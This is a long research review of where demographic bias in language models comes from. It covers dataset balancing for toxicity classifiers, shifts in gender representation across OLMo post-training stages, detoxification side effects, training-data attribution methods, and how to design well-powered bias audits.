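Researchers can also alter the smaller datasets they use to train a model for a particular task. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, studied this for toxicity detection with the language models BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. They created new examples by replacing identity words, so that each group appeared in similar contexts and had a similar share of toxic examples. This made the classifiers fairer and reduced bias from the task's own training data more effectively than the other methods they compared.

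The method changes both how often each group is mentioned and what its name is associated with. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comments about one group, of which 100 (10%) are toxic, and 500 about another, of which 300 (60%) are toxic. If researchers copy every comment and swap the group's name in the copy, each group will have 1,500 comments, of which 400 (27%) are toxic. The smaller group now has three times as many comments, but the bigger change for a classifier is that neither name helps predict toxicity any longer.

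Elsafoury and Katsigiannis found that bias in the pre-trained model mattered, but less than bias from the task's data. Like Dixon and colleagues' experiment with added Wikipedia passages, this suggests that biased task data causes biased classification. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis call bias in the pre-trained model "representation bias", by which they don't mean that a group is underrepresented. They also found that balancing the test data improved fairness scores, so a better score doesn't always mean a better classifier.

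Balancing works more easily for classification than for generation because a classifier can ignore which group a sentence is about. If "Muslims fast during Ramadan" becomes "Hindus fast during Ramadan", the sentence is still harmless, so its label is still right. But a model trained to generate text from such sentences would learn something false. Developers of a text generator therefore have to remove hostile associations while keeping true differences between groups, which simply swapping names can't do.

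Ali and colleagues also trained their 12 models to detect toxicity. Larger models flagged fewer harmless sentences as toxic, whichever corpus they were trained on, but "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" still caused unusually many false alarms. The researchers suggest that these words were probably overrepresented in toxic sentences in the classification data. But that data consisted of templates filled with identity words. If every word appeared in every template, none would have been more common in toxic sentences, and the association would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from pre-training.

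### The missing experiment on minority groups

None of these experiments varies how often the training text mentions a minority group while keeping what it says about the group the same. Kaneko and colleagues' mixtures come closest, but they involved only women and men, whom ordinary text mentions often. BERT and ALBERT had also already been trained on a great deal of text about both before the experiment. The results therefore can't show what happens when a group is rare throughout a model's training.

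When Trhlik and colleagues duplicated random sentences as a control, bias fell slightly. This duplication should have increased mentions of every group by roughly the same proportion without changing what the text said about them. The result offers only a little evidence about minorities, because repeated sentences contain no new information, each group's share of the mentions stayed about the same, and the bias score was an average over all groups.

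The evidence is clearer for the effect of mentions on factual knowledge. In a separate experiment on the same OLMo 2 models, *Rewriting History* tested simple facts such as the capital of France. When the researchers replaced recent documents that named both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris, the model learned fewer facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every recent document that named either part, this advantage disappeared.

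This second change was much larger, removing between 17% and 44% of the documents in full rather than only the mentions. This result suggests that a model trained on few mentions of a group would learn less about it, but not that the model's output would be more hostile.

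## Filtering and post-training: changes that pre-training data does not explain

An assistant shares its base model's pre-training data, so any difference in how the two treat groups must come from later training or from how researchers prompt them. Post-training can greatly change how often a model writes about women while leaving its stereotypes mostly the same. Filters applied before, during or after training can make a group rare even if the raw web mentions it often.

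### Women in OLMo 3's stories

Gadhia and colleagues tested four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3: the base model and the versions saved after instruction tuning, preference training (on pairs of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning. Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. Half of the 19,200 stories came from prompts that gave the worker's gender. The other prompts did not, so a classifier identified the gender from names, pronouns and other clues in the story. On stories with a stated gender, the classifier was right 90.5% of the time.

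The table shows how each stage changed the odds of a female character when the model chose the gender. These odds are the number of female characters divided by the number of male characters. The last column is an illustration for an occupation in which the base model writes about women half the time.

| Version | Odds relative to the base model | 95% interval | Women's share if the base share is 50% |
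|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Gadhia and colleagues describe a steady rise from stage to stage, but they compare each stage only with the base model, and the intervals overlap heavily. Most of the change came with instruction tuning, but the prompts changed at the same stage, so some of the shift may come from their wording. The base model received an unfinished text that began "I am thinking of someone who is a" and stopped at the start of the story, while the later versions received an instruction to write a story.

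Some preference for women also existed before post-training. In nearly all of the 84 occupations studied, the base model wrote about women at a higher rate than their share of US workers in that occupation.

The occupation mattered far more than the training stage. The odds of a female character were more than 1,000 times as high for secretaries as for carpenters. The statistical model applies the same multiplier to every occupation at a given stage, so it can't show whether post-training narrowed this gap. But male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters.

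When the prompt gave the gender, post-training made the stories less favourable to both men and women. By the last stage, regard had fallen by 1.6 standard deviations for men and 1.4 for women, who had started 0.2 higher. This may be because the prompts asked for the challenges each worker faced and tuned models follow that request more closely. The base model's stories about women varied slightly more in meaning than its stories about men, but after reinforcement learning they varied less, by about half a standard deviation.

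### Does the tuning data explain the shift?

OLMo 3's instruction data consists of about 2.1 million prompts with answers. Gadhia and colleagues found that female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7% more common than male words in this data, and that most of the 15 occupations were associated with men. They concluded that neither finding explains the shift towards women.

Thaler and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the earlier OLMo 7B, whose base model had underrepresented women. Its stereotype score, the average distance from an even split between men and women, fell from 0.35 to 0.21 after instruction tuning. The score then rose to 0.25 after preference training, by which point the model overrepresented women in most occupations. The instruction data associated occupations with male words 61% of the time and female words 39%. Thaler and colleagues suggest that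 women may have appeared more often because this mix is more balanced than the pre-training data.

The 7.7% surplus in OLMo 3's tuning data is weaker evidence against such an explanation than it seems. It describes the make-up of that data, while the odds ratio of 2.31 describes a change from the base model, so the surplus should be compared with the balance in the pre-training data. In Common Crawl, Esiobu and colleagues found 1.8 documents with "he" pronouns for every one with "she" pronouns, so the odds of a female pronoun were about 0.56. Moving from 0.56 to the tuning data's 1.08 would nearly double the odds, which is within the interval for instruction tuning. This is only a rough illustration, because OLMo 3 was trained on a different mix of text and its base model already favoured women in these stories.

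A total for the whole dataset can also hide a strong pattern in one kind of text. Suppose 5% of the gendered words are in stories about workers, where 80% of them are female, and the other 95% are split evenly between female and male. Female words would be only about 6% more common than male words overall, yet the model could learn to make most of its fictional workers women.

The figures for occupations are even less informative, because Gadhia and colleagues labelled gender only in the users' messages. Instruction tuning usually trains a model to write the answers, which may mention men and women in different proportions.

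The explanation Thaler and colleagues propose has a different problem. Data that is 61% male could move a male-dominated model towards an even split, but it probably wouldn't produce a female majority. The results for individual sectors don't match the data either.

| Sector | Base model's stereotype score | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
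| Installation and repair | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Protective service | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Cleaning | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average over all occupations | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

In the instruction data, 72% of the gendered words associated with computing and mathematics were male, compared with 48% for installation and repair. If the model's outputs had matched these proportions, its scores would have been about 0.22 for computing and 0.02 for repair. Instead, computing became almost perfectly balanced and repair stayed heavily skewed. Although the average score fell, scores rose sharply for cleaning and healthcare support, which had been close to balanced in the base model.

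Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer over another, so it could push the model past an even split. In the preference data for OLMo 7B, both the accepted and the rejected answers leaned towards men, but the average imbalance was 12.8% for accepted answers and 20.4% for rejected ones. Training the model to prefer the accepted answers could therefore favour female words. This explanation is plausible, but Thaler and colleagues didn't test it by training on altered data. It also can't explain what happened during instruction tuning, before the model saw these pairs.

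As with OLMo 3, the prompts also differed, with the base model completing sentences and the tuned models answering questions. Women's share rose between the base models and the assistants, but the evidence does not show which part of the tuning data, if any, was responsible.

### Stereotyped sentences barely change

The effects of post-training look very different on stereotype benchmarks. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 59.7% of CrowS-Pairs pairs both just before and just after post-training. The percentages imply a net change of one pair out of 1,677, from 1,002 to 1,001. Larger changes in individual categories partly cancelled out. The number of stereotyped choices fell from 305 to 286 out of 508 for race, and rose from 199 to 210 out of 320 for gender.

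They also measured the strength of these preferences in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, using the average difference in log-probability between stereotyped sentences and their counterparts. Only three of the nine comparisons covering gender, race and profession showed a change clearly different from zero, and all three were increases: 8.1% for gender and 14.1% for profession in OLMo 2, and 9.7% for profession in Qwen2.5.

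To find where in the model the preferences arise, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching. They ran each sentence normally and saved the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each word at each layer. They then ran the sentence again with random noise added to the word that names the group or occupation, which weakened the preference. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but put back one of the saved states. The share of the lost preference that this recovers is

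recovery = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (normal preference − noisy preference)

Before post-training, OLMo 2's gender preference was normally 0.241, and noise reduced it to 0.145. Restoring the first-layer state for the disrupted word raised it to about 0.212, recovering 70% of the loss. After post-training, the same step recovered 69%. Using the base model's saved states in the post-trained model, or the reverse, worked about as well as using a model's own.

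This suggests that post-training left the source of these preferences largely intact, but the test covers only part of them. In this example, noise removed about 40% of the preference, so patching can't locate the other 60%. All the traced models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and post-training had changed their weights very little. More extensive post-training might have a larger effect.

### How stories can change while sentence preferences don't

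A general shift towards women can greatly change who appears in a model's stories without changing its score on a stereotype benchmark. The table shows an invented model whose stories about nurses favour women as strongly as its stories about engineers favour men. Post-training then multiplies the odds of a female character by 3.14 for both jobs.

| | Nurses | Engineers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
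| Women's share before post-training | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Women's share after post-training | 93% | 44% | 68% |
| Log-odds in favour of the stereotype before | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Log-odds in favour of the stereotype after | 2.53 | 0.24 | 1.39 |

The model still favours women as nurses and men as engineers, so its score on a benchmark that counts stereotyped choices does not change. The average strength of the two stereotypes is also unchanged, because the increase for nurses cancels out the decrease for engineers. They would cancel less exactly in a real benchmark, which may have more stereotypes about one gender than the other.

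The form of the test may also affect the results. Post-training mostly teaches a model how to answer requests, and a request for a story resembles that training more closely than a pair of isolated sentences. The OLMo 3 and OLMo 2 results are therefore compatible, but they come from different models. Running both tests on the same versions of one model would be a better check.

### More women, described in similar ways

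A model can mention women more often without describing them in a less stereotyped way. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) found that language models wrote about women more often than men but still described the two differently. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which newer models have since replaced, for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without specifying gender.

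Women were the majority of characters in most occupations that men dominate in the US, although there was little change for plumbers, janitors, carpenters and technicians. In jobs that women already dominate, women's share of characters also exceeded their real share. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 never produced a non-binary character, and GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of the occupations.

Mickel and colleagues suggest that developers intervened to increase women's representation. They inferred this from the models' output and from comparisons with older research, so other changes to the training data could also be responsible.

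The size of the imbalance depends on the test. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), women were the main characters in over 80% of the stories for 35 of 106 occupations, while men exceeded that share for only five. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) also found more women than men, but the gap was only about 2%. It evaluated stories in batches, and the gap may be smaller because a model that writes several stories together can alternate between men and women.

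To compare descriptions, Mickel and colleagues collected at least 100 texts about each gender for each occupation and prompt, then looked for words significantly more common for one gender. Words about care, empathy and appearance were mostly associated with women, but words about family were more often associated with men. The words that distinguished men from women resembled those the models used when the prompt specified a gender. On average, this resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5.

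This is good evidence that the descriptions differ, but it doesn't show by how much. A word could count as significant whether it appeared in 60% of the texts about women and 40% of those about men, or in 95% and 5%.

Mentioning a group more often can even increase the total amount of stereotyped text. Suppose 30% of a model's stories about women contain a stereotype about them. If women's share of the stories rises from 40% to 70% and the model describes women exactly as before, stories that stereotype them will rise from 12% to 21% of the total.

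### Fine-tuning for a new task

Bias from pre-training seems to matter less when developers fine-tune a language model as a classifier. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and to detect toxicity in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used. Before fine-tuning, they tried reducing the model's bias, adding random noise to the model, or replacing its weights with random values, which erased everything it had learned in pre-training.

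Neither pre-training nor reducing the model's bias before fine-tuning did much to change the gender gaps in predicting occupations. For each occupation, Steed and colleagues compared how often the classifier predicted it correctly for women and for men. The gaps in classifiers with pre-training correlated at 0.93 with the gaps in those without it. The classifier still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones, however strongly the researchers reduced the model's bias before fine-tuning.

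The results for toxicity are less clear. The correlation was 0.64, and erasing pre-training modestly reduced the median bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay". The classifier without pre-training was only 67.4% accurate. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, labelling all of them harmless would have been about 90% accurate, so we can infer little about a working classifier from this one's errors.

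Bias in the fine-tuning data was a better predictor. A 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in how often the classifier recognised women relative to men. But the gaps between men and women hardly changed when Steed and colleagues removed biographies to balance the numbers of each in every occupation. Women's share therefore predicted the gap but didn't seem to cause it directly, likely because balancing the numbers doesn't change how the remaining biographies describe men and women.

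These results are consistent with the finding that stereotypes survive post-training. A classifier learns which labels to assign entirely from its fine-tuning data, whereas an assistant still generates text using word associations it learned in pre-training.

### How filters make groups rare

Filters for training data can leave a group underrepresented when they wrongly remove a larger share of the harmless text about that group than about others. Suppose the raw web mentions two groups 100,000 times each, and 5% of each group's mentions are hostile. A filter removes 90% of the hostile mentions of both groups, but it also removes 2% of the harmless mentions of one group and 30% of the harmless mentions of the other.

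| After filtering | Group with few false alarms | Group with many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mentions | 93,100 | 66,500 |
| Hostile mentions | 500 | 500 |
| All mentions | 93,600 | 67,000 |
| Hostile share | 0.53% | 0.75% |

The group with more false alarms is now rarer than the other, and a larger share of its mentions are hostile. Someone who examined only the filtered data might conclude that rarity caused the hostility, but the filter's mistakes caused both differences. Both groups' hostile shares are still far below the original 5%, which fits the finding by Trhlik and colleagues that deleting toxic sentences reduced bias overall.

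Filters that select for quality have less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on whole corpora with models trained on only the 10% of documents that a classifier rated highest. With filtering, the CrowS-Pairs score was 3.7 points higher for one corpus and 1.9 points lower for another. Two training runs on identical text can differ by about 3.4 points, so the decrease could easily be due to chance, and the increase is only slightly larger than chance would readily explain.

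Developers can also filter a model's behaviour after pre-training. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. DAPT trains the model further on harmless comments. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal states as it generates text, and GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained to avoid toxicity.

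The researchers measured each model's perplexity on tweets. A higher perplexity means that the model assigns the text a lower probability. The numbers in brackets show how many times higher the perplexity was than the original GPT-2's.

| Tweets | Original GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, white-aligned English | 70 | 222 (3.2) | 160 (2.3) | 202 (2.9) |
| Harmless, white-aligned English | 62 | 156 (2.5) | 133 (2.1) | 95 (1.5) |
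| Harmless, African American English | 193 | 540 (2.8) | 425 (2.2) | 328 (1.7) |
| Harmless, mentioning a minority identity | 129 | 425 (3.3) | 555 (4.3) | 384 (3.0) |

PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. All three methods raised perplexity on these harmless minority mentions by at least as large a factor as on toxic tweets in white-aligned English. Detoxification therefore made ordinary text about minorities less likely, even though GPT-2's pre-training data did not change.

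The evidence about dialect is weaker at these settings. Before detoxification, perplexity was three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and detoxification increased it by only a slightly larger factor on African American English. But as the researchers strengthened GeDi, the ratio between the two perplexities rose from about 3 to 385. Human raters also judged the detoxified models' continuations of tweets in African American English to be less relevant and less fluent than those of tweets in white-aligned English.

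The researchers trace these effects to the same kind of skewed data that makes toxicity classifiers flag harmless text about minorities. They compare this with Microsoft's Zo chatbot, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

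## Study designs that separate the explanations

Several causes can act at once, so separating them requires tests where the explanations predict different results. The table covers a case in which a rarely mentioned group has a higher toxicity rate than a frequently mentioned one. Each column shows what should happen to this gap if that column's cause were the only one.

| Test | Mention frequency | Association | Sampling error | Classifier errors | Post-training |
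|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give both groups the same large number of prompts | Stays | Stays | Shrinks or reverses | Stays | Stays |
| Have people score the outputs | Stays | Stays | Stays | Shrinks | Stays |
| Compare groups with similar associations but different mention frequencies | Rarer groups score worse | No gap | No pattern | No pattern | No pattern |
| Compare groups with similar mention frequencies but different associations | No gap | Groups with more hostile text score worse | No pattern | May look like association | No pattern |
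| Add training text about the group with its usual share of hostility | Shrinks | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Add only neutral training text about the group | Shrinks | Shrinks | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Compare the base model with later versions | Present from the start | Present from the start | Changes at random | Present from the start | Appears or changes later |

Adding only neutral mentions of a group changes both how often the group appears in the data and what it is associated with, so this experiment needs a companion that adds text with the group's usual share of hostility. Filtering has no column of its own because it works by changing frequency and association.

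Classifiers tend to produce more false positives on text about groups that web users often abuse, so researchers should check the classifiers' scores against human labels before comparing groups with different associations.

Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, requires a test that works at every stage. Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a question-answering test of bias, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer even when shown five worked examples. A test using stereotyped sentence pairs worked at every stage. On this test, the bias of OLMo 2 1B rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pre-training, so that bias began before post-training.

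### Tracing bias to documents in word embeddings

Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to an output or a bias score. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) presents a data attribution method for GloVe, an older system that represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. GloVe fits these vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other.

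One of their measures was whether science words lie closer to male words than arts words do. For each science or arts word, they calculated *g*, its average similarity to words such as "he" minus its average similarity to words such as "she". Then

bias = (average *g* for science words − average *g* for arts words) / standard deviation of *g*

A document's contribution is the bias with the whole corpus minus the bias without that document. Measuring this directly would mean retraining once for every document, so Brunet and colleagues estimate it. The corpus counts are the sum of the counts from each document, so they begin by subtracting one document's counts. They then estimate where each word's vector would move:

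new vector ≈ old vector − *H*⁻¹ × change in slope

The slope is how fast the training error rises as the vector changes, and it is zero at the old vector, where the error is lowest. *H* is how quickly the slope changes. Suppose the vector is a single number, removing a document changes the slope from 0 to 2, and the slope rises by 4 for every unit the number increases. The new lowest point is then 0.5 below the old one. Statisticians call this calculation an influence function. Finally, the researchers recalculate the bias with the new vectors. To save time, they hold GloVe's other fitted values constant and update only the test words that appear in the document.

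The researchers checked the estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining with several random seeds. The estimated and actual results agreed closely, with an *r*² of at least 0.985 for both corpora and both bias measures. Of 40 sets chosen for their predicted effect, 38 changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

Removing 1,000 selected *New York Times* articles, 0.07% of the total, reversed the science bias. In Simple English Wikipedia, removing ten selected documents cut the bias by 40%, while removing the ten ranked most biased by a version of PMI, a measure based on co-occurrence counts, cut it by only 4%. Across 2,000 random sets of words, however, bias calculated from PMI correlated fairly well with bias in the *Times* vectors (*r*² = 0.725). Co-occurrence counts can therefore predict a bias score without identifying the documents that contribute most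 to it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms.

Many influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. Removing documents moved rare words further than common ones and could move them in either direction. This fits the theory that rarity makes what a model learns less stable but not more hostile.

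The same approach could test why a model writes hostile text about a group. If scarcity is the cause, removing a representative sample of the training documents about the group should make hostile text more common. If association is the cause, removing that sample should have little effect, but removing only hostile documents should make hostile text less common, and removing only harmless ones should make it more common.

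### Attribution in language models

Influence functions are harder to apply to language models, which have far more parameters and no simple table of counts. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) adapted them to tests that differ from the training task, as bias tests usually do. But a list of the documents they identify as influential is useful only if those documents affected the output.

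Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested methods for attributing a model's outputs to its training data, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For a chosen grammatical feature or fact, they trained one model on the whole corpus and another without the sentences containing it. They kept the test items that only the first model got right. For those items, a good attribution method should rank the removed sentences as the most influential.

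For the largest model, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were correct for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% were correct for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". The best result for facts was 35%. Ordinary keyword search found the reflexive pronouns every time but did worse on facts than the best influence method.

Many of the other high-ranked sentences were still relevant. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France. If attribution works similarly for hostile text, many of the top documents for an insult about Mexicans might merely mention Mexicans. A researcher could then mistake an effect of association for an effect of how often the group is mentioned.

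Toxicity has also proved difficult to reduce by removing documents. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a small Pythia model on a billion tokens, ranked the documents by their influence on toxic sentences, and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but worsened perplexity on ordinary text by 21%. High-ranked documents often contained common, harmless words that would have helped the model predict almost any sentence.

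Coalson and colleagues subtracted each document's influence on harmless sentences and scored individual tokens instead of whole documents. They also penalised the model during training for predicting the worst 2% of tokens. Together these changes reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten. The penalty probably caused much of that reduction, so the result doesn't show how accurate the new scores are.

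To study differences between groups, it would be better to subtract the result for the same hostile sentence with another group's name. This would mostly cancel out documents that make the model abusive in general, leaving those that connect the abuse with one group.

Attribution methods also have difficulty telling abuse from text that responds to it. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The methods found far fewer of the unsafe examples when the harmless ones included polite refusals of toxic requests. A method with this weakness could confuse an article that condemns a slur with one that uses it. No method was best at every task, and simple classifiers sometimes did as well or better.

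Newer methods address some of these problems. *Concept Influence* (2026) traces a general trait instead of a particular sentence, because standard scores depend too much on wording. *f-INE* (2025) allows for randomness in training. Its test data includes 50 instructions about each of several people, such as Joe Biden, with answers slanted against that person. This design is promising for studying demographic bias because the researchers know which examples introduced the negative sentiment. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids calculating a separate gradient for every training example, and its estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

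Someone acting in bad faith could also pick whichever of these methods supports a claim and ignore negative results from the others, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns. Retraining is the best safeguard, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

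### Searching the training data

Searching a corpus for a model's own words takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data in about 4.5 seconds. It finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the data, keeps those made of the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their words match the prompt and response.

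Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the output. The tool also suits long answers better than the short continuations in most toxicity tests. It keeps one stretch of text per 20 tokens of the response, rounded up, which is 23 for a typical response of 458 tokens but only one for a continuation of 20. It would tend to discard a short insult made of common words, such as "are lazy". *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that searches by meaning, so it could find similar documents with different wording, but it searches for text that resembles the prompt, not the output.

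Searching the corpus could still help test whether a model's hostility toward a group the corpus rarely mentions comes from text about other groups. Researchers could collect the insults the model writes about that group and search for them alongside its name and the names of similar groups. If an insult appears only with the other names, the model may have learned it from text about those groups. If it often appears with the group's own name, that explanation is less needed.

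### Matching training text to prompts

A model can seem to exaggerate the bias in its training data simply because researchers compare different kinds of text. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. They used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", for each of 62 occupations. For each occupation, they measured

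amplification = |percentage of women in generated images − 50| − |percentage of women in training images − 50|

Women made up 25% of the people in training images whose captions mention an engineer and 10% in the generated images, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But many of the captions stated a gender, and the prompts didn't. Women made up 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions stated a gender and 10% in those whose captions didn't. The model showed no amplification when the generated images were compared only with this second group.

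The difference arises because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Captions also described different situations from those the model generated. For example, a training image of a "president" might show the head of a company, while the model usually generated a national leader.

Seshadri and colleagues made the training captions and the prompts more alike in several ways. They left out captions that stated a gender, selected the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, and then combined the two steps. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

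| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Standard | 12.57 |
| Those that don't state a gender | Standard | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | Standard | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't state a gender | Standard | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Those that don't state a gender | The same captions | 2.05 |

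Matching the captions to the standard prompts removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The 0.68 figure is less impressive than it looks, because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. Comparing 8.66 with 2.05 is fairer, because both figures exclude such captions. The results also varied by prompt. For "A portrait photo of" someone in an occupation, 8.72 points remained even after both matching steps. Matching helps to explain the imbalance people see, but they do use short prompts, so the imbalance can still do harm.

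Thaler and colleagues found that OLMo 7B wrote about women less often than its corpus did, but the same problem could affect this result because they compared ordinary corpus sentences with continuations of standard openings. In a matched test, researchers would take real sentences about each occupation, leave out those that reveal gender early, such as "the female engineer", and cut each remaining sentence just before its first gendered word. The model would continue these openings, and researchers would compare the gendered words it chose with those in the original endings.

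For toxicity, researchers could cut sentences just after a group's name, have the model complete them, and score the real and generated endings in the same way. The sentences should come from the same sources as the training data but not appear in it, since the model may have memorised text it was trained on. If association explains the bias, the generated endings for each group should be hostile about as often as the real ones. If rarity adds hostility, the generated endings should be hostile more often than the real ones, especially for groups that are rare in the training data.

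### A worked audit

The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* separates four possible problems in a bias test: unrepresentative coverage, biased human labels, stereotypes in the test text, and scoring methods that treat groups differently. Auditors have to address these problems before they can draw conclusions about training data.

The numbers in this example are invented. Auditors take one continuation from each of 200 prompts about group A, which appears rarely in the training data, and 2,000 prompts about group B, which appears often. A classifier marks 12% of the continuations about A as toxic and 6% of those about B, a gap of 6 points. Because there are so few prompts about A, the 95% interval for the gap is wide, from about 1 to 11 points.

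People then score a sample of continuations about each group. They find that false alarms account for 3 points of A's rate and 1 point of B's, and that the classifier missed no toxic text. The corrected rates are 9% and 5%, so the gap falls to 4 points.

The prompts about A are also more often hostile (50%, compared with 30% for B), and hostile prompts lead to more toxic text. The auditors write a new set of 2,000 prompts for A, 30% of them hostile. A's corrected rate falls to 7% and the gap to 2 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points if we ignore uncertainty in the human labels. In a real audit, the new prompts would also move the gap up or down by chance.

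The classifier and the sampling each account for 2 points of the gap when the steps are taken in this order, but a different order can give a different split.

| | Original prompts | Equal prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier scores | 6.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Corrected scores | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |

If the auditors had equalised the prompts first, that step would have removed 2.8 points and the classifier correction only 1.2. The two causes overlap because the classifier's false alarms about A are mostly on hostile prompts. It wrongly flags 5% of the continuations of A's hostile prompts, compared with 1% for A's harmless prompts and for all of B's. The share of prompts that are hostile is 20 percentage points higher for A than for B, and 20% of the 4-point difference in false alarm rates is 0.8 points. Either step removes those 0.8 points, so they are counted under whichever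 step comes first.

For the same reason, the separate effects don't sum to the combined effect. Correcting the classifier alone removes 2 points and equalising the prompts alone removes 2.8, a total of 4.8, but doing both removes only 4. Averaging each correction's effect over the two orders in which they can be applied gives 1.6 and 2.4. These sum to 4, but only because averaging splits the shared 0.8 points equally.

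The auditors then look to the training data to explain the remaining 2-point gap. Group A has 10,000 mentions, of which 8% are hostile, and group B has 1,000,000, of which 4% are hostile. The gap could come from the difference in the number of mentions or in the share that are hostile, so the auditors add two more groups.

| Mentions in the training data | 4% of mentions hostile | 8% of mentions hostile |
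|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Group B: 5.0% toxic | Group D: 6.8% toxic |
| 10,000 | Group C: 5.4% toxic | Group A: 7.0% toxic |

Groups mentioned equally often but with different associations differ by 1.6 to 1.8 points, while groups with similar associations but different mention frequencies differ by 0.2 to 0.4. Association therefore appears to explain most of the remaining gap, but the evidence is weak. With 2,000 prompts per group, the interval for the difference between C and B runs from about −1.0 to 1.8 points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.4 points would take about 48,000 prompts per group.

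Gaps in real tests can be even smaller. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports toxicity rates for the model VaultGemma-1B of 0.38% on BOLD prompts about Black people and 0.11% on those about white people. If these were the true rates, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 5,300 prompts per group with one continuation each. BOLD averages fewer than 2,000 prompts per racial group.

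### How many groups a study needs

Groups C and D might also differ from A and B in ways the auditors didn't measure, such as the other meanings of their names. Comparing many groups makes it less likely that one such difference explains the result. The number needed to detect a correlation *r* between, say, mention frequency and toxicity, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, is about

*n* = 3 + (2.8 / *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

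| True correlation | Groups needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |

Most tests have too few groups to reliably detect even a correlation of 0.5. ToxiGen has 13 groups, which gives about a 41% chance of detecting it, and BOLD's seven religious and spiritual groups give about a 20% chance. The lack of a significant correlation in a study this small is weak evidence that mention frequency doesn't matter.

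Using more prompts per group reduces the number of groups a study needs, but only to a limit. If true toxicity rates average 10% across groups with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each group has 100 prompts, sampling error adds about as much variation as the real differences do. A true correlation of 0.5 will then be measured as 0.35 on average, and detecting it will take about 61 groups. With thousands of prompts per group, the number of groups needed would fall towards 29, but no lower.

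Separating the effects of frequency and association takes still more groups if the two vary together. If their correlation across groups is −0.7, so that rarer groups tend to have more hostile text, estimating either effect separately takes roughly twice as many groups. Yahia and colleagues' frequency-controlled correlation uses a much larger sample of thousands of sentence pairs. But pairs about the same group share that group's mention frequency, so they provide more evidence about association than about rarity.

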